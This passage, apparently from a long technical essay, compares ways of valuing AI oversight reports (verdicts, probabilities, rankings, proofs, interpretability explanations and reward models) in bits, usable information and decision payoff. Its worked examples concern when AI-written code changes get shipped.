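Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the AI model raised accuracy by 0.10, and showing similar reviews raised it by 0.08. Highlighting random words raised it by 0.07, even though random highlights carry no information about whether a review is honest. A gain in people's performance therefore does not measure the information in an explanation. In another experiment, on whether product reviews were positive, the effects ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. People's unaided decisions there already contained nearly all the information the explanations could have provided, and a buyer could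 have found this out before paying for any explanations.

The last demonstration is the closest to AI oversight. Guo and colleagues trained one small language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. The task was to tell which model had written a given text. The explanations listed one to five features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. Three features were enough to give an ideal reasoner about 96% of the theoretic value, and more made little difference. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for a human auditor and made the actual decisions. Its accuracy didn't measurably improve with one or two features, but rose by 0.02 with three and by 0.04 with five. The simulated auditor improved between three and five features even though the extra features added little information, so it was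 not using all the information in the first three.

A buyer can also aim explanations at what people miss. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts SHAP, a common method that credits each feature with a share of the prediction. The adapted version highlights features that add value beyond people's own decisions. In an experiment, showing crowdworkers both kinds of explanation reduced errors more than showing them ordinary SHAP alone.

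### What a proof is worth

Mathematical proofs are the extreme case of this problem. A theorem follows from its axioms, so an ideal reasoner who accepts the axioms is already certain of the theorem and learns nothing from the proof.

An ordinary reader does learn something from a proof, but only a few bits of information. Suppose an AI system supplies a computer-checked proof that one of the ten code changes meets its specification. Whether the change meets its specification is a yes/no question, so the answer provides at most one bit on average, however long the proof is. If the proof cost 5,000 dollars, each bit cost at least 5,000 dollars.

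One bit is the maximum, reached only when the odds are even beforehand. If mathematicians already consider a conjecture 95% likely, learning whether it is true provides 0.286 bits on average. A proof would improve their logarithmic score by 0.074 points, while a disproof would improve it by 4.32.

The search for a proof can also fail. Suppose an automated prover finds a proof for 80% of sound changes and never finds one for a defective change. If "no proof found" counts as a fail, then t = 1 and f = 0.2, and the prover provides 0.61 bits per change. At 500 dollars per attempt, a bit costs 820 dollars, compared with 18.8 dollars for the verdict process.

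This comparison leaves out the main advantage of a proof, which is that a small program can check it line by line, whoever wrote it. The price of 18.8 dollars applies only if the buyer has already measured the reviewer's error rates on a set of test cases. With a proof, the buyer gets verified information without those test cases, although the proof doesn't show that the specification itself was right. A proof may also contain methods that help with later proofs, and then its price depends on reuse, as the checker's does.

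Finzi and colleagues find the same puzzle in AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess at a superhuman level without human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, but the trained network stores megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. The computation that produced the network added essentially no information by Shannon's measure. They conclude that the measure goes wrong because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power.

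### Information a reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a repair in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They describe a reader by a set V of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. The reader's remaining uncertainty about Y after seeing X, written H_V(Y | X), is the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any method f in V can achieve, where f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to the true answer. The usable information, which they call predictive V-information, is

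I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information. For example, encrypted messages carry full information about an opponent's plans by Shannon's measure, but a reader who can't break the code can use almost none of it until someone decrypts them. *Data Checklist* (2024) states that a feature computed from the data creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use.

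In the earlier example of feet and metres, a change is defective exactly when its two functions use different units. Suppose an AI system adds an explanatory note saying whether the units match.

| Reader | Usable bits without the note | Usable bits with the note | Price per bit if the note costs 10 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs up each function separately | 0 | 1 | 10 dollars |
| Compares the two functions | 1 | 1 | No finite price |
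| Understands neither the code nor the note | 0 | 0 | No finite price |

The value of an explanation depends on who reads it. As a reader becomes more capable, that value can rise because they can now understand the explanation, or fall because they no longer need it.

Limiting the reader also makes information easier to estimate. Mutual information is hard to estimate for complicated data such as text or images. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated reliably from a sample if V isn't too rich, with an error that typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes bits of usable information as a common scale for a wide range of comparisons. But each figure applies only to a particular reader, so a developer who replaces its reviewers has to measure again.

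### Structure a reader can learn

Usable information still measures what a report reveals about a chosen question. Finzi and colleagues instead want to measure how much reusable structure a reader can learn from data, without choosing a question first. They look for the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

among all programs that run within a time limit T. The length of the best program, |P|, is what they call epiplexity, and it stands for structure. The other term stands for whatever still looks random to a reader with that much time. Xu and colleagues limit only the methods a reader may use to make predictions, but here the limit also covers the effort of finding a good method.

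Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the result of applying a simple rule 48 times to a row of 64 black or white cells. One rule produced patterns that the models learned almost immediately, so there was little information of either kind. Another produced results that looked entirely random, and the models learned nothing from them. With a third, rule 54, the models kept improving as training continued, and epiplexity was high. All three rules are about equally short, so Shannon's measure would not show this difference.

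More computing power doesn't always increase the epiplexity of the same data. In a further test with rule 54, epiplexity rose at first as the models learned recurring shapes and how they collide. Beyond a certain computing budget it fell abruptly, probably because the models could apply the rule step by step, which takes a much shorter program.

Epiplexity has another weakness as a unit for pricing oversight. As Finzi and colleagues acknowledge, it counts structure whether or not that structure is relevant to a particular task. If a defect checker were priced in epiplexity, the buyer would also pay for everything the checker had learned about the programmers' style.

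### Guaranteed accuracy and the cost of checking it

Another approach is to ask what an explanation lets someone prove. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small language models to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers found that each model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. They then used this explanation to prove lower limits on the models' accuracy.

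Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs is also a proof, but it takes a lot of computation. To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues used their explanation to cover many inputs at once and assumed the worst case wherever the explanation left something open. They estimated how many floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, it would take to check each proof.

| Proof | Operations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
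|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the model's overall structure | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. But the last step reduces computation by a factor of only 16 and lowers the guarantee by 25 points. The guarantee doesn't depend on computation alone. A proof about as long as the last one, but without one mathematical trick, guaranteed only 34.9%. Explanations that matched the models more closely also tended to give better guarantees for the same amount of computation. This is why *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations for both accuracy and simplicity.

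Dividing guaranteed accuracy by the number of operations would not give a sensible price. The shortest proof in the table guarantees about 12 times as many percentage points per operation as the middle one, but a buyer who needs guaranteed accuracy of 90% can't use it. The operation count also excludes the researchers' work in finding the explanation, though the researchers could spread that work over all 151 models because the same proof methods applied to each.

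The main obstacle to proving guarantees about larger models is that small unexplained effects add up. Researchers have to assume in the proof that these effects combine in the worst possible way, so the guarantee can soon become worthless even if the effects are harmless in practice. They also had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to build the proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity of many layers of a network with a single set of features. The resulting limits are meaningful for some individual layers but guarantee nothing about a whole model, and the method isn't yet practical for large models.

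It is easier to estimate a network's output than to prove a guarantee about it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the estimates had less than a hundredth of the squared error of ordinary testing in some cases, for the same amount of computing. These two kinds of oversight can be compared in one unit, squared error for a given amount of computing, because both estimate the same number and the researchers can compute the right answer. But the networks were untrained, with random weights, and the method is accurate on average over such networks, with no guarantee for any particular one.

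### Accurate reward models can be poor teachers

The models that developers most often buy or build for oversight are reward models, which they usually judge by accuracy, the share of answer pairs ranked correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy can be a poor guide to a reward model's value in training. A language model learns from differences between the rewards for answers it is likely to give. If those differences are small, training is slow, however accurate the ranking. The time needed to improve by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of these rewards, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time about ten times longer.

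An invented example shows how a less accurate reward model can train a language model better. Answers A, B and C are ranked from worst to best, and the language model currently gives A or B almost every time.

| Reward model | A | B | C | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |
| Less accurate | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 2 of 3 |

The accurate reward model gives A and B almost the same reward, so the language model has little to learn from. The less accurate one quickly trains it to choose B. For a language model that already chooses between B and C, the accurate reward model is better, because the other would train it to choose wrongly. Razin and colleagues prove in general that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. They also prove that the best reward model depends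 on the language model being trained, so a reward model has no single training value. They confirmed the pattern in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Other results support this. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments in which reward models of similar accuracy produced markedly different language models. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward models that scored higher on a standard benchmark, RewardBench2, tended to produce worse language models. Accuracy on the prompts used in training predicted the language model's quality much better, so part of the problem is testing on the wrong cases.

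*R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.37 between reward models' accuracy on one benchmark and performance after training. The correlation was 0.95 for a score that also depended on a check of the models' stated reasons. But the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow would weaken almost any correlation.

*RoboReward* (2026), by contrast, reports a strong positive correlation between the accuracy of reward models and the performance of simulated robots trained with them. It measured accuracy by the average size of the errors in the rewards, which reflects how far apart the rewards are as well as their order. That may be why this measure predicted training results better than the share of correctly ranked pairs does.

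## Does the same amount of information buy equally good decisions?

One of the candidate units was decision payoff, also called the value of information. The decision analyst Ronald Howard argued in 1966 that probabilities alone can't show how much an uncertainty matters to a decision-maker, because that also depends on the consequences of each outcome. If u(a, X) is the payoff from action a in state X, and p(y) is the probability of receiving report y, the value of the report is

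V = Σ p(y) maxₐ E[u(a, X) | Y = y] − maxₐ E[u(a, X)]

In the first term, the buyer picks the best action after reading the report, and in the second, the buyer picks without it. A buyer who updates correctly can't lose on average from having the report, because they can always ignore it. But a developer who would ship the code regardless of what is in the report gets no value from it, however many bits it contains.

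For a buyer who cares only about average profit, V is an amount of money. For a buyer who dislikes risk, V is commonly defined as either the rise in expected utility or the most the buyer should pay for the report. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against comparing problems by the rise in utility when risk attitude matters. The buyer in the examples below cares only about average profit.

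### Payoffs for the ten code changes

Suppose shipping a sound change gains 1, shipping a defective one loses L, and blocking gains nothing. The buyer decides about each change separately. If a change is defective with probability q, shipping it has an expected payoff of (1 − q) − qL, so the buyer ships when q is below 1/(1 + L). Without any report, q is one half. At L = 1, shipping and blocking both have an expected payoff of 0, and at L = 20 the buyer blocks everything, which also gives 0. Perfect information would be worth 5 in both cases, because the buyer would ship only the sound changes, and on average there are five.

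A change that passes the verdict process has a 10% chance of being defective, so shipping it is worth 0.9 − 0.1L on average. At L = 1 this is 0.8, and since half the changes pass, ten verdicts are worth 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4.0. At L = 20, shipping a passed change would lose 1.1 on average, so the buyer blocks every change and the verdicts are worth 0.

The probability process identifies a quarter of all changes as certainly sound, which the buyer ships, and a quarter as certainly defective, which the buyer blocks. Shipping a change from the unsettled half has an expected payoff of (1 − L)/2, which is never positive when L is at least 1. The reports are therefore worth 2.5 at both L = 1 and L = 20.

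With the ranking, the buyer ships changes starting with the safest and has to choose where to stop. The third-safest change, for example, is sound if at least three of the ten are sound.

| Position from the safe end | Chance of being sound | Payoff from shipping, L = 1 | Payoff from shipping, L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.979 |
| 2 | 98.9% | 0.979 | 0.774 |
| 3 | 94.5% | 0.891 | −0.148 |
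| 4 | 82.8% | 0.656 | −2.61 |
| 5 | 62.3% | 0.246 | −6.92 |
| 6 | 37.7% | −0.246 | −12.1 |

The ranking is worth 3.77 at L = 1, where the buyer ships five changes, and 1.75 at L = 20, where the buyer ships two.

| Process | Bits | Value at L = 1 | Value at L = 5 | Value at L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 7.29 | 3.77 | 2.60 | 1.75 |
| Verdict | 5.31 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Probability | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

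Each process costs 100 dollars for the ten changes, so ordering them by bits or by payoff also orders them by bits or payoff per dollar. The order by bits is ranking, verdicts, probabilities. The order by payoff is verdicts, ranking, probabilities at L = 1 and probabilities, ranking, verdicts at L = 20. At L = 5 it differs from all three of these orders. For L of 1 or more, the orders by bits and by payoff match only when L is between about 2.8 and 4.

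The reusable checker shows how far the two measures can drift apart. On the ten changes it provides 2.78 bits, little more than half as many as the probability process. Yet at L = 1 it is worth 3.0, against 2.5. (It also costs ten times as much if the buyer uses it only on these ten.)

The value of a report also depends on what else the buyer can do. Suppose L is 20, a shipped sound change is worth 100 dollars, and the buyer can still order a perfect check of any change for 50 dollars, which is half a unit of payoff. Checking a change that passed is now worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the ten verdicts are worth 2.0 instead of nothing. The probabilities are still worth 2.5. The ranking rises to 2.65, or more if the buyer can order the checks one at a time and learn from each. The option to order checks makes the ranking the best purchase, even though the reports themselves haven't changed.

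### When every buyer agrees

Some reports are better than others whatever the buyer's payoffs. David Blackwell worked out in the early 1950s when this happens. One report is a garbling of another if someone who sees only the better report could produce the worse one by adding noise, without any further look at the state. Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, give Blackwell's theorem as the equivalence of three statements about processes P and Q:

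- In every decision problem, a buyer who updates by Bayes' rule does at least as well with P as with Q.
- Q is a garbling of P.
- The posteriors under P are a mean-preserving spread of those under Q, which means that one can get them by splitting each posterior under Q into others with the same average.

The garbling condition is easy to test when each process is a table of probabilities. As Rosenthal (2025), in *Prior-Free Blackwell*, writes it, E is a matrix with a row for each report and a column for each state, and E′ is a garbling of E if

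E′ = GE

for some matrix G that has no negative entries and whose columns each sum to 1. G describes the noise. For example, someone who reverses one in eight of the verdict process's answers at random will be right 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 80% of the time, which is exactly the checker's reliability. For any given change, then, no buyer could do better with the checker's answer than with the verdict.

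The verdict and probability processes are unranked because a buyer can't convert either one's reports into the other's. The probability reports leave half the changes unsettled, and the buyer can only guess on those, so verdicts made from them would be right 75% of the time overall, not 90%. Converting the verdicts into probability reports would require a report that only defective changes get. But sound and defective changes can each pass or fail, so any report the buyer makes from the verdicts, even with added noise, will sometimes appear for both.

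Blackwell's order ranks only one of the six pairs among the four processes, the verdict process and the checker. The values at L = 1 and L = 20 show that it doesn't rank the ranking process against either verdicts or probabilities. It doesn't rank the ranking process against the checker either, because the ranking is worth more at L = 1, but a buyer who only needs to know how many changes are defective learns something from the checker and nothing from the ranking. The order also doesn't rank the checker against the probability process, for the same reasons that it doesn't rank verdicts against probabilities. Even when it ranks two processes, it doesn't show how much better one is, as Immorlica and colleagues point out.

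Their paper is about a reader who may or may not know where a report came from, and the probability process fits that description. It behaves like a perfect reviewer who handles half the changes and a coin-tosser who handles the rest, with every answer signed. Removing the signatures is a garbling that leaves the buyer with verdicts that are right 75% of the time and cuts the information from 5.0 bits to 1.89. At L = 1 the buyer loses nothing, because the unsigned verdicts are also worth 10 × 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 2.5. At L = 20 the unsigned verdicts are worth 0, so the entire value of the reports comes from the signatures.

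A weaker order can rank more pairs, but it applies to a different kind of buyer. Rosenthal considers a buyer who has no prior, sees the full long-run distribution of reports, and prepares for the worst case consistent with it. The condition for this buyer is the same except that G can be any matrix. Under this order the verdict and probability processes tie, because either lets the buyer work out the overall defect rate after correcting for known errors, as with the red-teaming judges earlier. A reviewer who is right 51% of the time would tie with them too. These ties are reasonable for someone who wants the overall rate and can wait for unlimited reports, but they don't help the buyer decide which of ten changes to ship.

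### Every measure of uncertainty belongs to some decision

Anyone who measures information in bits has chosen a decision problem, knowingly or not. This follows from a result in Frankel and Kamenica's *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (2019), which they describe as essentially a restatement of a known one. They define the cost of uncertainty in a decision problem as the expected payoff of someone who will learn the state before acting, minus the best expected payoff of someone who has to act now. A measure of uncertainty is the cost of uncertainty in some decision problem if and only if it is zero at certainty and concave, meaning that its graph bulges upwards, so that no report raises it on average. Entropy meets both conditions, so it is the cost of uncertainty in some decision problem.

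Entropy is the cost of uncertainty in some decision problems, such as stating a probability and receiving the logarithmic score, or choosing an encoding that minimizes average message length. According to Frankel and Kamenica, it is never the cost of uncertainty in a problem where all payoffs are finite. A developer deciding whether to ship code faces finite payoffs, so entropy doesn't exactly match the developer's cost of uncertainty.

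For yes/no questions we can see which decisions the bits stand for. A simple problem has two actions and a cutoff r, the probability at which the best action switches. Shipping a change is a simple problem with r = 1/(1 + L), once we divide the payoffs by 1 + L so that the gain and the loss add up to 1. If the probability of a defect is q, the cost of uncertainty is

q(1 − r) when q is at most r, and (1 − q)r when q is above r

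Frankel and Kamenica prove that every yes/no decision problem is equivalent to a mixture of simple ones. For example, the case with L = 20 and an optional perfect check is equivalent to 20 parts of a simple problem with a cutoff of 0.025 and one part of a simple problem with a cutoff of 0.5. The buyer switches from shipping to checking at the first cutoff, and from checking to blocking at the second.

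Entropy is the mixture in which cutoff r has weight 1/(r(1 − r)). This follows from multiplying the expected loss at each cutoff by its weight and integrating over all cutoffs. Cutoffs above q contribute the integral of q/r from q to 1, which is −q ln q, and cutoffs below q contribute −(1 − q) ln(1 − q). The sum is the entropy in natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 gives bits. With equal weight on every cutoff, the sum is q(1 − q)/2, half the expected Brier loss.

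As noted earlier, the logarithmic score gives more weight than the Brier score to extreme ratios of harm. The difference is large when expressed in terms of L.

| Range of L | Share of weight, Brier score | Weight, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 50% | Unlimited |
| 1 to 10 | 40.9% | 2.3 |
| 10 to 100 | 8.1% | 2.3 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.9% | 2.3 |
| Above 1,000 | 0.1% | Unlimited |

Measuring in bits gives every tenfold range of L the same weight, however extreme the range. Once the payoffs have been rescaled, a defect ten million times as bad as a lost sound change therefore matters as much to the total as one ten times as bad. The verdict process provides 0.531 bits per change, all from decisions with L between 1/9 and 9, because outside this range a verdict never changes what the buyer does. The probability process provides 0.5 bits, of which 0.424 come from the same range and 0.076 from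 more extreme decisions.

Some plausible measures of information, such as the distance between the prior and the posterior, don't equal the value of information in any decision problem. Suppose a buyer pays a reviewer one dollar for every percentage point by which a report moves the probability. If the two possible answers are equally likely, a perfect report moves the probability 50 points and earns the reviewer 50 dollars. But the reviewer could first give a hint that is right three times in four and then reveal the truth. The hint moves the probability 25 points, and the truth then moves it 25 points further if the hint was right or 75 points back if it was wrong. On average the reviewer earns 62.50 dollars for the same information. If the buyer pays by the bit instead, they pay for 0.189 bits for the hint and an average of 0.811 bits for the truth, which add up to the 1 bit they would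 pay for in the full report. Frankel and Kamenica prove that, among payments that are never negative and are zero when beliefs don't move, only those that equal the value of information in some decision problem never reward revealing information in stages.

### The largest advantage one report can have

A buyer who doesn't know which decisions lie ahead could ask how much difference, at most, the choice between two reports might make. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, define the informativeness gap of one forecaster over another as the largest advantage in expected payoff that the first gives over the second in any decision problem. Without a limit on the stakes, the gap could be made arbitrarily large, so they require each action's payoffs in the two possible outcomes to differ by at most 1. They also assume that people take the forecasts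 at face value, so the definition works for miscalibrated forecasters too.

For calibrated forecasters, the gap can be computed from each forecaster's curve S(t), the average amount by which the forecast p falls below t, counting zero whenever p is above t. One forecaster is at least as good as another in Blackwell's order exactly when its curve is nowhere lower. If the curves cross, neither forecaster ranks above the other, and the gap in each direction is twice the greatest distance by which one forecaster's curve is above the other's.

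| t | S(t), verdicts | S(t), probabilities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.025 | −0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.425 | −0.025 |

The verdicts' largest advantage is therefore 0.15, at a cutoff of 0.5 (L = 1). The probabilities' largest advantage is 0.05, at cutoffs of 0.1 (L = 9) and 0.9 (L = 1/9).

The figures 0.15 and 0.05, which suggest that verdicts are the safer choice, depend on how Feng and colleagues limit the stakes. At L = 20, the probabilities are worth 0.25 per change and the verdicts nothing. To meet the limit, we divide the payoffs by 21, which shrinks the probabilities' advantage to 0.024 even after the doubling in the formula. This shrinkage doesn't apply to a developer for whom a shipped sound change is always worth 100 dollars while the cost of a defect varies. In that developer's units, over ten changes, the probabilities lead by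 2.5 at L = 20, while the verdicts lead by 1.5 at L = 1.

#### Miscalibrated forecasts

Feng and colleagues use an example about rain to show that a better-calibrated forecaster can be less useful. It rains on half of all days. One forecaster always says 50%, which is perfectly calibrated but tells people nothing new. A second says 0% or 100% on 99% of days and is always right when it does. On the remaining days it says 49% when the true chance is 51%, or the reverse. The second forecaster is slightly miscalibrated, but people do at least as well with it as with the first in every decision.

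A third forecaster says 99% whenever it is going to rain and 1% whenever it isn't. Nobody would do worse with this forecaster than with the constant 50%, because a forecast that is always on the correct side of 50% never leads to a worse choice than 50% would. Feng and colleagues write that some people would do worse, but by their own formula the advantage of the constant forecast is zero. Some people would, however, do worse with the third forecaster than with the second. Someone who cancels an outdoor event unless the chance of rain is below 0.5% would always cancel with the third forecaster, even though it never rains after a 1% forecast. With the second forecaster, the event would go ahead on 99% of dry days.

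Verdicts labeled "99% sure" provided a gain of 0.323 bits each when scored in an earlier section, but a buyer with L = 20 who believes the label would do better without them. The buyer ships when the chance of a defect is below 4.8%, so a 1% chance looks low enough. But each passed change loses 1.1 on average, and ten such verdicts lose the buyer 5.5. Verdicts can therefore provide a positive amount of verified information and still lead to a large loss, if the buyer's decision depends on exactly the part of the forecast that is wrong.

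Measures of usefulness must also be sensitive to tiny changes in the stated probabilities. Suppose a forecaster says 50.1% before events that never happen and 49.9% before events that always do. These forecasts are almost identical to a constant 50%, but someone who acts only when the forecast is above 50% will be wrong every time. Feng and colleagues prove that any measure that closely tracks the informativeness gap must change abruptly in such cases. A buyer can still estimate the gap from a record of forecasts and outcomes, though halving the margin of error takes about four times as many cases.

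#### Tests on language models

Feng and colleagues tested the measure on four older language models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus. The models forecast ten kinds of event about rain and the price of Bitcoin, which gave 60 pairs of forecasters to compare. Exact dominance was rare, but in more than 80% of pairs, at least one model never trailed the other by more than about 0.05 in any decision problem. In essentially all pairs, at least one model never trailed by more than 0.1. In nearly 60% of those, the other model did trail by more than 0.1 in some decision problem, which gives a buyer a clear reason to choose the first.

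On one rain task, Gemini had the better Brier loss, 0.232 against 0.252, and Qwen had the slightly smaller calibration error, 0.358 against 0.365. The informativeness gap was 0.215 in favour of Gemini and 0.082 in favour of Qwen. Gemini's largest advantage was at a cutoff of 0.65 and Qwen's was at 0.23, so a user who acts on fairly low probabilities of rain should still prefer Qwen. On a Bitcoin task, Gemini and GPT-4o mini were nearly tied on both standard measures, with Brier losses of 0.284 and 0.283, but the informativeness gaps were 0.118 in favour of Gemini and 0.042 in favour of GPT-4o mini. The forecasts were poor in absolute terms, since always answering 50% gives a Brier loss of 0.25. The experiments are better evidence that the ranking depends on the measure than that any of these models was worth using.

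The researchers also tried six standard methods for correcting miscalibrated forecasts. In nearly half of all cases, temperature scaling made the forecasts worse by more than 0.05 for some decision problem. Histogram binning did so in roughly 30%. A buyer who judges a correction only by the calibration error may therefore pay for one that makes decisions worse.

### A little information can be worth nothing

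The benefit of information may not be proportional to the amount a buyer buys, although a price per bit suggests that it is. In 1984 Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed, in a seemingly general model, that the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. Chade and Schlee (2000) explain in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* that useful information must therefore have increasing returns over some range, because its marginal value has to rise above zero at some point.

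The reason is that weak evidence often doesn't change what the buyer does. The table shows this for verdict processes that differ in accuracy, each applied to all ten changes.

| Accuracy | Bits | Value at L = 1 | Value at L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.29 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 90% | 5.31 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 95% | 7.14 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 97% | 8.06 | 4.7 | 1.85 |
| 99% | 9.19 | 4.9 | 3.95 |
| 100% | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

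At L = 20, the verdicts are worthless until they are right more than 95.2% of the time. At that accuracy they already provide 7.24 of the 10 bits, so the remaining 2.76 bits account for the entire value of 5. A developer who spreads a modest budget thinly over all the changes could gain many easily obtained bits without making better decisions.

At L = 1 the pattern reverses, and the first 0.29 bits are worth 1.0, a fifth of what perfect information is worth. The buyer starts exactly undecided between shipping and blocking, so even weak evidence is enough to decide it. Radner and Stiglitz's result depends on assumptions that exclude this case. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* notes that they also assumed finitely many states and possible reports, which rules out most studies of how much information to buy. It gives conditions for a similar result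 in a more general setting. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* finds a condition that depends only on how the reports relate to the state, so a buyer could check it without knowing anyone's payoffs.

Whether returns increase also depends on how the amount of information is measured. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that returns never increase under one natural measure, but almost always increase over some range under another. If the probability process settles a share s of the changes, it provides 10s bits and is worth 5s at any L of 1 or more, so every bit is worth 0.5. At L = 20, a developer with a small budget should therefore settle a few changes with certainty before gathering weak evidence about all of them. Whether weak verdicts from repeated runs on the same change can add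 up to a strong one depends on how their errors are related.

### Averaging over decisions

A developer who knows the stakes can still use payoff as a single unit. Suppose a company's AI-written changes arrive in batches of ten. Half the batches are for prototypes, with L = 1, 40% are for internal tools, with L = 5, and 10% are for a payment system, with L = 20. Across these batches, the average payoff is 3.10 with the ranking, 2.80 with the verdicts and 2.50 with the probabilities. If each costs 100 dollars a batch, one unit of payoff costs about 32 dollars with the ranking, 36 with the verdicts and 40 with the probabilities.

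This average has several properties a price needs. It has a true zero, it adds up across separate batches, and it lets the company say that one process delivers 1.24 times as much value as another. The company can also use it to compare a ranking with a set of verdicts without converting one into the other. Calculating it requires only the probability of each state given each report, and the payoffs.

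Someone who sells reports to many unknown buyers can average in the same way. If the buyers' cutoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Brier score is a reasonable unit for their average benefit, and the verdict process is better value for them than the probability process, as it was in the earlier comparison in Brier points.

But choosing a fixed set of weights means deciding whose decisions matter. Equal weight on all cutoffs gives half the total to people who would rather ship a defective change than block a sound one, and less than 5% to those for whom a defect is more than 20 times as bad as losing a sound change. That may suit a vendor of weather forecasts, but for a developer who wants to stop an AI system from leaking credentials, most of the weight would go to other people's decisions. Weights chosen to match bits give unlimited weight to extreme stakes that no real buyer has.

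A company that sets its own weights has to state how many sound changes it would accept blocking to avoid shipping one defect, and revise its prices whenever that number changes. If the payment system's share of the batches grew to 80% and prototypes made up the rest, the average value of the verdicts would fall from 2.80 to 0.80, and the probabilities, at 2.50, would become the best purchase. Other companies couldn't reuse these prices unless their stakes were similar.

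The average also hides that the payment system team gets nothing from the verdicts. The company may accept this if it has to buy one process for everybody. If it can buy separately for each team, it should get verdicts for the prototypes, rankings for the internal tools and probabilities for the payment system. The average value then rises to 3.29 per batch at the same cost. To choose what to buy for each team, the company needs that team's payoffs but no common weights.

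## Do exchange rates and costs settle down when a process is run many times?

When a buyer had one verdict or one probability report per code change, the better purchase depended heavily on the stakes. But many oversight processes are cheap enough to run again, and after fifty runs of either process, most buyers would be nearly certain about every change. Perhaps only the speed of reaching near certainty matters then, which would give a single exchange rate. To find out, suppose the buyer can rerun the verdict process and the probability process on the same change, and that each run errs, or leaves the change unsettled, independently of the other runs. We leave out the reusable checker because a fixed program would give the same answer every time.

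### How fast errors disappear

A buyer who receives verdicts follows the majority, while a buyer who receives probability reports looks for a run that settles the change and guesses if there isn't one.

| Runs per change | Error with verdicts | Error with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 1.56% |
| 9 | 0.089% | 0.098% |
| 10 | 0.089% | 0.049% |
| 11 | 0.030% | 0.024% |

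The verdicts start well ahead, but from ten runs on the probability reports stay ahead. (The tenth verdict doesn't lower the error because it can only confirm the majority or produce a tie.)

In the long run, the important number is the factor by which each extra run shrinks the error. Herman Chernoff showed in 1952 how to calculate it. For reports y about a change that is either defective or sound, it is

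ρ = min Σ P(y | defective)ᵗ P(y | sound)¹⁻ᵗ

where the minimum runs over all t between 0 and 1. For verdicts, the minimum is at t = ½, where the sum is 2√(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6. For the probability process, reports of 0 and 1 drop out of the sum because each occurs in only one of the two states. Only the report of 0.5 remains, so ρ = 0.5. An extra probability report halves the error, while an extra verdict reduces it to about 60% of what it was, averaged over many runs. Since 0.6 to the power 1.36 is 0.5, one probability run is worth about 1.36 verdict runs in the long run.

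Measured in bits, one probability report is worth 0.94 verdicts after a single run. After two runs, the reports are worth slightly more than the verdicts, because two reports provide 0.750 bits and two verdicts provide 0.742.

Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, extend Chernoff's idea from error rates to payoffs. They consider a buyer with finitely many possible actions and states, and compare the expected payoff after n runs with the payoff from perfect information. The shortfall is approximately

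c ρⁿ / √n

where c depends on the buyer's prior and payoffs, but ρ depends only on the process. The process with the lower ρ is therefore eventually better for any such buyer, whatever the stakes and however common defects are. Both processes in our example break technical assumptions of the theorem (no report may be conclusive, for instance), but the exact errors in the table shrink at the rates that ρ predicts.

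"Eventually" can mean different numbers of runs for different buyers. A buyer with L = 1 needs ten runs per change before the probability process is reliably better, but at L = 20 it is better from the first run. With two runs per change, the probability reports on all ten changes are worth 3.75 and the verdicts are worth 3.05.

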